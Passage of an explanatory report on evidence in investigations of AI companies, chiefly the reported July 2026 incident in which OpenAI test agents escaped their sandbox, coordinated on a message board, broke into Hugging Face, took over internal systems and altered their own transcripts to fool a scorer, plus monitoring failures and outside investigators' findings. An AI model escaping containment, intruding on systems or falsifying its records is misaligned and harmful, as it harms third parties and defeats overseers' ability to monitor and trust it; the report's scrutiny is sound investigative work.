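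Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified that Microsoft began testing GPT-4 in India before the deployment safety board had approved the model. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes the episode as one of the red flags that led the directors to fire Altman. The episode is easier to check than Murati's conversation because it depends on two dates, the start of the test and the approval, and both companies should have records of them. The dates would show whether someone broke the rule requiring approval first, but not who at OpenAI knew, since Microsoft ran the test.

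OpenAI's lawyers got Campbell to agree that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety is better than xAI's. That concession makes her a more credible witness, because she was evidently not trying to help Musk, but it has no bearing on whether OpenAI followed its own rules.

| Witness | Subject | Basis | Possible interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murati | Altman's statement about the legal department | First-hand for both conversations; from memory | Runs another AI company, but wanted Altman to stay |
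| Toner and McCauley | Altman's truthfulness with the board | First-hand for board matters; partly reported for staff matters | Helped fire Altman and may want to justify it |
| Campbell | GPT-4 test in India | From memory; company records could confirm the dates | Former employee; rated OpenAI above xAI |
| Shivon Zilis, former director | Release of ChatGPT without telling the board | First-hand; from memory | Works for a Musk company and has four children with him |
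| Joshua Achiam, OpenAI official | Altman's honesty | First-hand, for their own dealings | Works for OpenAI |
| Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chairman | Altman's disclosure of financial conflicts | First-hand; Altman wrote a note listing them | Chairs the company |

Zilis has the strongest personal ties to Musk of anyone in the table. She said the board had "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI released ChatGPT without informing it. Minutes or emails from late 2022 could confirm this. Without them, her account needs support from a director with no connection to Musk.

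### Testimony in Altman's favour

Achiam testified that he felt Altman had been honest in all their direct dealings, according to The Standard. As an employee, Achiam had a reason to speak well of the chief executive, but he had also publicly objected to the company's treatment of outside critics in October 2025, saying this was "possibly a risk to my whole career", as The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reported. His testimony deserves some weight, though a person can be honest with one colleague and mislead another, as Murati described.

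Taylor testified that Altman had been open about his investments in companies that do business with OpenAI. That statement does not address safety, and Taylor joined the board only after the events of November 2023.

Altman testified, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," and said he did not believe he had misled people in business. Such a general denial is hard to test against any record. OpenAI's lead lawyer accused Musk's team of offering "character assassination" in place of evidence. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI also argued Musk had been content with a for-profit company when he thought he could control it.

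### Why the verdict settled none of this

The nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and found that Musk had missed the deadline for suing. They could reach that verdict without considering whether Altman or Murati was honest, so it is not evidence that they believed Altman or disbelieved Murati. Musk said he would appeal.

Even if the case had been filed in time, it might not have produced a finding on safety. The jury would have had to decide whether OpenAI's leaders broke a commitment to keep it a nonprofit, and it could have done that without deciding whether OpenAI skipped a review of a particular model. In the tobacco case, by contrast, the central issue was whether the companies' statements were true.

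The testimony still has value because it was given under oath, opposing lawyers could challenge it, and it identifies people and events a regulator could ask about. It should be graded "unproven" as evidence that Altman lied about the review, and as reasonably good evidence that OpenAI's senior staff disagreed about whether the review applied.

### California's investigation

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, already had some authority over OpenAI's safety reviews. He cleared the company's restructuring in 2025 under a binding agreement that required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). During the Musk trial, a coalition of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic groups asked him to revisit the agreement because of the new evidence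 (Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026)).

Bonta's formal investigation began that summer for a different reason. In July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

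In August, the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) issued its own subpoena over the intrusion, and City & State Pennsylvania (2026) reported that 15 states had joined in demanding more transparency. The states' statements need checking as carefully as OpenAI's. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes OpenAI as having "released" an experimental model in July, but the company had been testing the model internally and lost control of it.

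California filed suit on November 16, 2026. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and created a public nuisance. The state makes these allegations, which are not findings, "based on information and belief", a standard legal phrase meaning that it believes them but does not claim first-hand knowledge.

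### The assurances and the evidence

In the complaint's introduction, the state paraphrases several assurances it attributes to OpenAI. All of them are claims about safeguards, so records of how OpenAI ran its tests could show whether they were true.

| Assurance, as California describes it | Evidence that California cites | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental testing took place under strict control and constant oversight | OpenAI missed or ignored signs for weeks, and learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later | Records of what staff saw before the attack, and when |
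| OpenAI monitors its models robustly | In October OpenAI reported that agents used inside the company had been able to interfere with monitoring | The dates on which OpenAI found each weakness |
| Test environments are secure enough to contain the models | Agents reached the internet; OpenAI reportedly admitted losing control of agents over 80 times | A description of each incident and the total number of tests |

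OpenAI's explanation of the attack weakens its first assurance. The company says it did not know what its agents were doing until Hugging Face told it. If that is true, it helps OpenAI show that it did not knowingly allow the attack, but it also means that OpenAI was not constantly overseeing the test, since the attack lasted two and a half days. OpenAI has also admitted that it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*.

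Under California's consumer law, the state must show that a statement was likely to deceive the public, but not that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone. This makes its task easier than the government's was against the cigarette makers, though it must still show exactly what OpenAI said and when. The date matters because an assurance OpenAI gave in 2024 could have been accurate then but inaccurate by July 2026, when its models were far more capable.

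Whether the second assurance was deceptive depends heavily on what OpenAI knew at the time. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI published its discovery about monitoring in early October and, a month later, research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Both disclosures count in OpenAI's favour as openness. They would be evidence of deception only if the company had known of the problems earlier and kept promising robust monitoring.

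### "Over 80 times"

According to the complaint, OpenAI "recently admitted" to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR reported that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found.

An admission to a regulator is strong evidence, because a company has little reason to exaggerate its own failures. But the public has only California's summary, so it is unclear whether "lost control" was OpenAI's phrase or how the company defined it. The term could cover anything from an agent opening a forbidden web page to one breaking into another company's servers.

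Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that OpenAI reported these incidents itself and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. The complaint does describe other serious incidents, including unauthorised access to a foreign government's health database and an attack in which agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's systems.

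The number also lacks a denominator. Eighty failures in 1,000 tests would be alarming, while 80 in 10 million would suggest that the safeguards nearly always worked. But even a rare failure could do great harm, just as a rare error in Horizon could ruin a subpostmaster. The figure is better read as a minimum, because it includes only incidents that OpenAI noticed, and a company with weak monitoring will miss some.

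How the court counts violations will affect the size of any penalty even more than it did in New Mexico. California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and it has named two OpenAI entities. If the court counted one violation per incident, the maximum for 80 incidents would be:

80 incidents × 2 defendants × $2,500 = $400,000

If it instead counted one million Californians who received a misleading assurance, the maximum would be $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it tests its models.

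### What the subpoenas produced

California alleges that OpenAI "thwarted" its investigation. According to the complaint, the company answered the subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, which described selected incidents in general terms. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reported that Bonta's office also says OpenAI did not answer its "detailed questions".

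If this account is right, California sued without the kind of evidence that decided the earlier cases. The EPA had DuPont's blood tests, and New Mexico had Meta's internal surveys. The opening of California's complaint relies mainly on what OpenAI has published or admitted and on reports by outsiders. Those sources are enough to show that containment failed, but they are much less informative about what OpenAI's managers knew before July and what they decided to do about it.

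The suit lets California seek the missing records through discovery, which could produce them. It came about seven weeks after the September subpoena, a short time for a company to search and review a large volume of internal records. That could partly excuse OpenAI for delivering little, but it would not excuse the state's other allegation, that OpenAI refused to list incidents it already knew about. A judge can settle the dispute by reading the requests and the replies.

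OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told NPR that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the major AI developers have found. He said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to do so. He also said that since the attack it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

Pusateri is right that the problem is not unique to OpenAI. According to NPR, Anthropic and Meta have also reported that their AI systems broke into places they shouldn't have. Their reports are relevant to whether OpenAI was unusually careless, but they don't excuse an inaccurate assurance. Improvements made after July can't show that the earlier safeguards worked, though they may affect what changes a court orders.

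### Whether staff felt free to speak

California also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from raising safety concerns. This matters for the rest of the case because investigators often learn from worker testimony which internal records to request.

In October 2026 OpenAI fired several safety researchers. The company alleged a "breach of trust", while the researchers said that their dismissal would make other safety staff afraid to speak up (CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026)). The reason for the firings is disputed. Koch (2026) argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that they show the danger of letting AI companies regulate themselves. Koch supports AI whistleblowers professionally, so this is informed opinion from one side of the argument.

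OpenAI's use of subpoenas against its critics may also have discouraged people from talking. In 2025, as part of the Musk litigation, it subpoenaed documents from two advocacy groups, Encode and The Midas Project. According to The Decoder, both groups said the subpoenas covered their communications with former OpenAI employees. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, called this intimidation. Kwon replied that OpenAI was looking for conflicts of interest and links to competitors, and that Encode had taken Musk's side in the case. Whatever OpenAI's motive, former employees who learn that it can obtain such messages have a reason not to send them.

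The complaint quotes current and former employees who warned of "a meaningful risk" that rapid progress could lead to an irreversible loss of control. This prediction shows that some staff were worried, but it is not evidence that any particular assurance about testing was false.

### Other states and the Federal Trade Commission

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1, 2026, in what its attorney general called the first lawsuit of its kind by a state. PPC Land (2026) counted ten claims in the complaint, including fraudulent misrepresentation, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The state alleges that OpenAI suppressed internal safety warnings and falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). Florida prosecutors are separately conducting a criminal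 investigation into ChatGPT's conversations with a gunman who killed two people at Florida State University in 2025.

Eight more states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT harms children, gives dangerous medical advice and encourages delusions and violence. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children and would keep improving the model. These suits are about a product that the public uses, so chat logs and internal tests of ChatGPT will be the most useful records. Little of the evidence will be useful in both these suits and the California case about escaped agents.

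The Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. Since the agency expects companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before making them, the date of each internal test could matter as much as its result.

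### Self-deleting messages

All these investigations depend on the internal records still existing. In February 2026, OpenAI accused xAI of "systematic and intentional destruction" of evidence in a separate competition lawsuit that xAI had brought against it. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accuses Musk’s xAI of Destroying Evidence in Court Fight* (2026), OpenAI said xAI had directed employees to use messaging tools that automatically delete messages after a set time, even though xAI was planning to sue.

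OpenAI, xAI's opponent, made this allegation and stood to gain from it, but the problem it describes is real. The Philip Morris executives broke an explicit order to preserve documents, whereas automatic deletion can erase a message before any judge can issue an order, without anyone deciding to destroy that particular message. The other side must then show when the company first expected a lawsuit and why it left the deletion setting on.

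Some messages may survive on a recipient's phone or in a screenshot. If none do, lawyers can still question the people who wrote them, but can rely only on those people's memories.

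## Outside investigators at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

On July 29, 2026, sixteen days after OpenAI's agents lost access to Hugging Face, three outside researchers began work inside OpenAI at its invitation. They saw more than a thousand unredacted records of what the agents did, whereas California alleges that its subpoenas produced little beyond public material. The researchers had agreed to study the agents' behaviour but not OpenAI's safeguards or response, so their findings can test only some of OpenAI's claims.

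The attack grew out of ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into software and retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI was running it on GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, and meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. The agents found ways to message each other and get online, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face, which announced the intrusion on July 16. After a security alert on July 19, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed logins. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned that it was responsible for the attack when it heard that the logins had already been cancelled. On July 21 OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role and said the models had been trying to steal the test's solutions. When Hugging Face later published a 23-page report, OpenAI added seven bullet points to its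 statement, Fortune (2026) reported.

### Six days on site

Two of the three researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, work for METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI. The third, Ryan Greenblatt, works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and published on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's own report. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their terms in detail.

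The agreement listed seven questions the researchers could ask. Six were about which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed to the attack. That question was fair, since many of the tasks turned out to be impossible, but it was also the most likely to lead to a cause outside the company.

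The outside investigators' main evidence was about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning during a run, and a copy of the agents' message board with over 70,000 messages and files. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the internal model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated it and said its own researchers could not use it either.

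METR took no fee, but it accepted free computing credits and spent about $400,000 worth on the analysis. Credits are a weaker incentive than cash because METR cannot pay salaries with them, but using them meant the team depended on OpenAI for its tools as well as its evidence. METR also uses access and credits from AI companies in its other research.

### What OpenAI controlled

OpenAI set the period under investigation as June 26 to July 13. It chose June 26 because an agent first gained administrator access to an internal service that day, and July 13 because that was when the attack on Hugging Face ended. These limits are sensible for a study of the attack, but they exclude the agents' first message board, in May, and their takeover of parts of OpenAI's own systems, which continued until July 19.

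The limits on what the researchers could ask mattered more than the limits on dates. They could not assess the safeguards, the extent of the breach, how the behaviour arose in training, or the quality of OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to ExploitGym agents using an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop, according to OpenAI's technical report. The researchers had no mandate to ask why, even though this important decision fell within the dates they could examine.

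OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published text, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The report therefore opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the authors' conclusions. This is more useful than no statement, because the authors have staked their reputations on it. But they decided what was important, and their conclusions concern only the seven questions.

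Readers can see some of the cuts. OpenAI withheld details of how it had trained the internal model and how much computing power some agents could use. The researchers' private report contained over 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI let them publish 30. They paraphrased others in curly brackets to distinguish them from quotations.

OpenAI commented on several drafts, and the authors corrected errors and also changed the structure, emphasis and tone. In a footnote, they acknowledge that METR relies on good relationships with AI companies. They worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and they write that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. Their admission is a reason to suspect that they softened the wording, but not to doubt the counts.

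Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and did not check its claims. OpenAI says their assessment informed its analysis, but that does not mean they endorsed the report.

### How the evidence grew between visits

OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit. The researchers kept asking for more data, and by the end they had about sixteen times as many transcripts as at the start.

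| Visit | Transcripts | How OpenAI selected them | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, then about 285 | Searches for signs of the break-in | Unknown |
| August 5–6 | The same 285 or so | As before | About 30% of the activity related to the attack |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 in all | A simple search for agents that had used the main message board | A little over 90% of activity on the board |

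The complete copy of the message board arrived late on the last day of the first visit. The researchers' first draft warned that they could not draw confident conclusions. On August 3 they proposed a much broader set of data, but offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted the offer, saying the broader data would take substantial time to assemble.

On the second visit, the researchers checked how much was missing from the transcripts. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the researchers could trace only three of those to an agent in the transcripts. With so small a sample, the true share of traceable Hugging Face messages could have been anywhere from about 4% to 48%. OpenAI then repeated the check with about 300 messages, put the share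 at roughly 30%, and invited the researchers back to see a fuller set of transcripts.

The investigators ran the test again on their third visit with another 100 messages. This time they traced 93 to the exact actions that had produced them and probably identified the author for another six.

This check is one of the best parts of the investigation because it let the researchers use the message board to estimate how many transcripts they lacked. DuPont's regulator had no easy way to tell how many test results were missing from the company's files. The result probably also gave the researchers leverage, because OpenAI otherwise faced a published report based on less than a third of the relevant activity. However, the message board records and the transcripts both came from OpenAI, and the check cannot detect agents that communicated only by other means.

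The additional transcripts changed the findings. The researchers had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project, but learned on the third visit that it was the name of an agent. They also did not discover until that visit that agents had tampered with some of the transcripts.

### Transcripts that the agents had altered

The agents had altered the record of their own actions in at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%. The researchers found only small, obvious alterations, which appeared to be experiments. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer that they expected to read the transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated, but OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check.

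The 7% figure is a minimum, because more skilful alterations would be harder to notice. The researchers thought extensive hidden tampering was unlikely, since in that case they would have expected to see some moderately skilful attempts, but they could not rule it out.

People faked the coal dust samples and deleted the tobacco emails, so investigators could ask who had a motive. But a company can hand over an AI agent's transcript without knowing that the agent has falsified it. The altered transcripts also weaken the comparison with Fujitsu's error logs, which were trustworthy partly because the engineers were not writing for a judge, whereas many of these agents acted believing that something would judge them on the record.

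However, the agents seem to have expected the scorer to look at their actions and not their reasoning. The researchers searched for agents planning to falsify their reasoning and found none. In this incident, agents were therefore often more candid in their reasoning than in the rest of the transcript, and they discussed cheating there. Agents that expect investigators to read their reasoning may be less candid.

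Records from outside OpenAI partly corroborate the transcripts. Hugging Face reported cutting off the attackers on July 13, the same day the transcripts show agents losing access.

### Relying on AI to read the evidence

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process). The three researchers could not read them all, so they had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol search, classify and summarise them. The copies produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, but the researchers called the copies "often-unreliable". One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The first search for deception missed the altered records.

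GPT-5.6 Sol was also an awkward choice of analyst because about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of it. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen logins to submit malicious code under a harmless description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers saw no sign that the model was lying to them, but were not confident they would have noticed.

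The share of agents found to be interested in tampering with their transcripts also depended on how the researchers defined that interest. A strict search found clear interest in at least 20% of the agents, while looser criteria had produced estimates of around 50%.

Some findings are more exposed to these errors than others. If the analysis identifies an agent discussing the attack, a person can check the transcript. The total of about 700 attackers is less certain because it comes from an AI classification of every transcript. Findings that something did not happen are the weakest. The searches found three to six agents that considered alerting a human and none that did, but if the model missed a warning, nobody would know to look for it. The researchers checked their estimated timings by asking OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates were accurate to within a few minutes.

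### What the outside report added

The most important correction concerned the agents' motive. In July OpenAI said that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. The researchers found that, within hours of discovering each other, the agents had worked out how to generate the answers themselves. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers. Hiding the solutions better would therefore not have removed the main reason for the attack. OpenAI had labelled its July findings preliminary, so its account was probably an honest mistake.

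OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary of its technical report, acknowledges that most of the agents already had the answers but still describes looking up solutions online as "a primary driver" of the incident.

The researchers also found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and some 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had disclosed the collaboration at a security conference on August 5. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI had not published the prompt it gave the agents. The outside report describes some of the prompt's instructions, which told agents to use one specific weakness in the target software and warned that they would fail if they used another method. The agents discussed this rule at length and then tried to get around it.

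OpenAI's account is more informative about the company's own failures. An internal team saw message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. The June 27 alert came next, followed by a July 4 outage that led to a security investigation. Tests resumed on July 7, four days before the break-in at Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs. These disclosures, like OpenAI's admissions to California, are credible.

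OpenAI's reassurances need more caution. The company normally uses software to monitor the reasoning of many of its agents, but was not running it on these tests. It calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI improved that monitoring with knowledge of this incident, so success on the same transcripts is weak evidence that it would catch a different kind of attack. The outside researchers did not test OpenAI's claim.

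Wijk and colleagues write that an agent found two working Hugging Face logins on July 10, while OpenAI counts fourteen. OpenAI told the researchers that rebuilding the software service in early July had erased the earlier message board. According to its technical report, staff preserved the old service's storage. If the early messages survive there, an investigator could use them to find out what the agents were doing before the attack. OpenAI also describes the warning signs differently in its two publications. It writes in one that they "could have" led to an earlier response and in the other that they "should have", which acknowledges that the company fell short.

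### Whether the terms were too narrow

A day before the agreement with OpenAI, METR set out what it thought a thorough investigation would need. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises these requirements.

| METR's proposal | Access at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run all the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
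| Complete transcripts or test environments | Nearly complete transcripts for the main period |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Outside the scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site, with some drafting elsewhere |

Critics argue that these terms kept the investigators away from the most embarrassing subjects, including the warning signs and the takeover of OpenAI's own systems. They also object that OpenAI could edit the text, supplied the AI that analysed the evidence, and can choose not to invite the investigators back. They say the company gained a reputation for openness without accepting real scrutiny. Some want an independent body with legal powers, like the agencies that investigate plane crashes.

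Supporters of early access can point to how quickly the report appeared, 44 days after the attack ended. By comparison, DuPont's result on a newborn's blood took almost twenty years to reach the EPA. OpenAI also invited the researchers back twice to address gaps they had identified. Before the visits, METR had said that a narrower first investigation could establish basic facts sooner than a full one.

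The critics are right that the investigation did not test whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, and OpenAI should not cite it as if it had. But the investigation corrected the public account of why the agents attacked, and no other outsider had published an analysis of so many transcripts. Those benefits justify accepting a narrow invitation if the investigators disclose the terms, as these did. Someone with powers that OpenAI cannot limit still needs to examine the excluded questions.

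### The Frontier Risk Report

Earlier in the year, METR had tried a different arrangement, which was not prompted by any particular incident. It assessed whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without human knowledge or permission. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, the companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and supplied non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally.

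METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report covering all four companies. The companies received a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. METR made minor changes in response to their comments.

This gave METR more control over the published text than it had in some earlier evaluations, which companies could review and approve. But a company could withdraw without METR telling anyone, until it approved the use of its non-public information. Readers therefore cannot know whether another company started and dropped out, perhaps because it disliked the findings. Companies could also remove or anonymise facts about themselves, and METR mentioned these changes only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions.

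METR said that because of these relationships, it set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the assessment. One reader commented that the evaluator depends on the relationship more than the company does.

The investigation at OpenAI covered one named company and one set of events, so outsiders can compare its findings directly with what OpenAI said. The Frontier Risk Report is less useful for checking an individual company's claim, because companies could have their information anonymised, but it is better suited to showing whether a risk exists across the industry. Its main advantage is that METR does not have to wait for an accident. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues that assessing a whole company at regular intervals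 is more promising than assessing each model when it goes on sale, since agents can cause harm inside a company before any release. For example, OpenAI never intended to release the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

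## Which kinds of evidence proved reliable

In the seven cases, the most reliable evidence came from records that staff kept for their daily work before any dispute began, and from measurements by people outside the company. Reports that companies prepared for regulators were the least reliable, because the companies knew how an unwelcome figure would hurt them. Testimony varied the most in reliability. It was sometimes the only evidence that a practice existed, but it rarely showed how common the practice was.

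| Kind of evidence | What it can prove | How it fails | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside measurement | How much of a hazard or disease there was | May come decades late; rarely identifies who was responsible | Chest X-rays of coal miners |
| Routine log | That a fault occurred, and when staff noticed it | Omits what nobody reported; staff may mislabel entries, and AI agents may alter them | Fujitsu's notes on Horizon; OpenAI's transcripts |
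| Internal study | What the company had reason to believe | The method may be weak | Amazon's Project Soteria |
| Candid message | What a named person knew or wanted | An extract can mislead; the writer may be wrong | The 1963 tobacco memo on nicotine |
| Report written for a regulator | What the company told the regulator | The company can omit or falsify results | Coal dust samples; DuPont's 1997 reply on PFOA |
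| Systematic staff interviews | How widespread a practice or opinion is | Staff may fear reprisals; the interviewer needs access | Washington State's survey at Amazon's Kent warehouse |
| Volunteered testimony | That a practice exists, and where to look for records of it | Volunteers may not be typical | Miners' accounts of faked dust tests |
| Leaked documents | What the company knew by a certain date | The leaker chooses what to take | Frances Haugen's Facebook files |

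A source's reliability depends on the question it is used to answer. An X-ray is better evidence of a miner's illness than any memo, but it cannot show whether a foreman cheated on a dust test. Researchers have measured the accuracy of several kinds of evidence, most thoroughly injury records and workers' estimates of their own exposure.

### Employers' injury records

US injury statistics come mainly from employers, who fill in a survey for the Bureau of Labor Statistics. In *How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness is Missed By the Current National Surveillance System?*, Rosenman, Kalush and colleagues (2006) tested the survey in Michigan for 1999 to 2001. They checked the names of people whom employers had reported as injured or ill against workers' compensation claims, which are insurance claims for harm at work. They compared only cases with more than seven days off work.

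Adjusted for the size of the survey sample, the estimates were 13,685 people a year on both lists, 17,115 only in the survey and 48,579 only in the compensation claims. The survey therefore included 30,800 of the 79,379 known cases and missed 61%.

Both lists presumably missed some cases, so the team estimated how many using capture–recapture, a method also used to count wild animals. If the second list contains half of the people on the first, the method assumes that it contains half of all injured people, including those on neither list. The team applied this separately to different types of injury and workplace, and the share missing from the survey rose to 68%. The method works only if being on one list does not affect the chance of being on the other. An employer that handles a compensation claim is probably more likely to remember the injury when filling in the survey, in which case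 the true share is higher still.

The 61% figure measures missing cases, and employers may not have hidden all of them. In some large companies, one person handles compensation claims and another keeps the injury log. An employer may also have logged an injury as light duty, which would keep it out of a count of cases with days off. When the team could match only companies, not individuals, the survey seemed to miss far less, between 10% and 26% depending on the counting method. But that comparison assumed that injuries reported by the same company on different lists had happened to the same people, which the team knew was often untrue.

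OSHA's own audits of employers' injury logs were at first much more reassuring. The agency audited about 250 workplaces a year, out of some 130,000 in industries it considered highly hazardous, and a contractor that analysed the audits found the logs more than 90% accurate. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, then reviewed how inspectors had carried out 753 of these audits. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2009) reports that inspectors interviewed workers in only about half of them. In 72% of the audits with interviews, inspectors spoke to fewer workers than the procedure recommended. They therefore completed the recommended interviews in only about one audit in seven.

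The interviews were the only part of the audit that did not rely on information from the employer. Without them, an inspector could only compare the employer's injury log with its medical, absence and accident records, and would miss any injury the employer had kept out of all of them. The audits also took place about two years after the injuries, when many of the workers had left. The Michigan study is better evidence of how many injuries go unrecorded, because workers can pursue compensation claims even when their employer disputes them. But it covers only one state, and its data are more than twenty years old.

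GAO also surveyed a random sample of doctors, physician assistants and nurse practitioners who specialise in treating workers. More than a third said that employers or workers had pressed them to give less treatment than an injury needed, so that nobody would have to record it. This supports what former first-aid staff told the Senate about Amazon, and suggests that the pressure is common among employers. Workers have their own reasons to keep an injury off the log, such as fear of being dismissed or of losing a bonus for a low injury rate. OSHA agreed with GAO's recommendation to require inspectors to interview workers during audits.

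### Workers' estimates of exposure

Workers remember where they worked much better than what they were exposed to there. Teschke, Olshan and colleagues (2002), in *Occupational exposure assessment in case–control studies*, reviewed research that checked workers' answers against company records, air samples and urine tests. Workers' job histories generally agreed with the records 70% to 90% of the time. But their estimates of exposure typically explained only about 20% of the variation in measured exposure, with a range of 3% to 71% across studies. Specialists who estimated exposure from job descriptions and similar information did only slightly better, at about 30%.

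Part of the mismatch comes from the measurements. An air sample covers one shift, while interviewers usually ask about a worker's normal exposure. That exposure can be ten or a hundred times higher on one day than on another. In a Dutch study of paint, food and vehicle factories, the typical figure rose from 14% to 23% once the researchers removed this daily variation. An inspector who takes a single sample can therefore be badly wrong about a workplace even if the sample is accurate.

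Teschke and colleagues also found that workers were better at judging exposures they could smell, see or feel, such as solvents, coarse dust and vibration. Workers did better when they could compare their own exposure with something else, such as the noise of a well-known machine, and when interviewers asked about "degreasers" instead of using chemical names. Showing people a list of substances worked better than asking an open question.

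A common worry about such accounts is recall bias, the tendency of sick people to search their memories harder for a cause. Most of the studies that compared sick and healthy people found little difference in accuracy, although answers people volunteered were more prone to the bias than answers to a list. A miner's black lung is therefore a weak reason to doubt their description of the dust, though it is still a good reason to ask how the interviewer found them.

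More recent research on skin exposure has found similar problems. *Causes of irritant contact dermatitis after occupational skin exposure*, a 2021 review, describes a study that compared questionnaires with direct observation of wet work, meaning tasks that keep the hands wet. Workers reported doing wet work for about twice as long as observed, but only about half as often. In another study, only half of the people who did a lot of wet work said so, and 40% of those who did not said that they did.

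Checking workers' answers against another estimate is less informative than checking them against a measurement. *Validation of JEM Soignances Job-Exposure Matrix*, a 2025 study of 12,219 French health workers, compared self-reports with exposures that researchers had inferred from job titles and workplaces. The two methods gave similar results for 10 of the 16 links between health and the way work was organised. Where the methods disagreed, the comparison could not show which was wrong.

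Most of the miners and warehouse workers in the earlier cases described events, such as a manager moving a dust pump or a first-aid worker discouraging a visit to a doctor. The exposure studies did not test memory of such events. They give good reason to be careful with a worker's estimate of dust levels, but much weaker reason to doubt a worker's report that someone moved the pump.

### Interviews and surveys at Boeing

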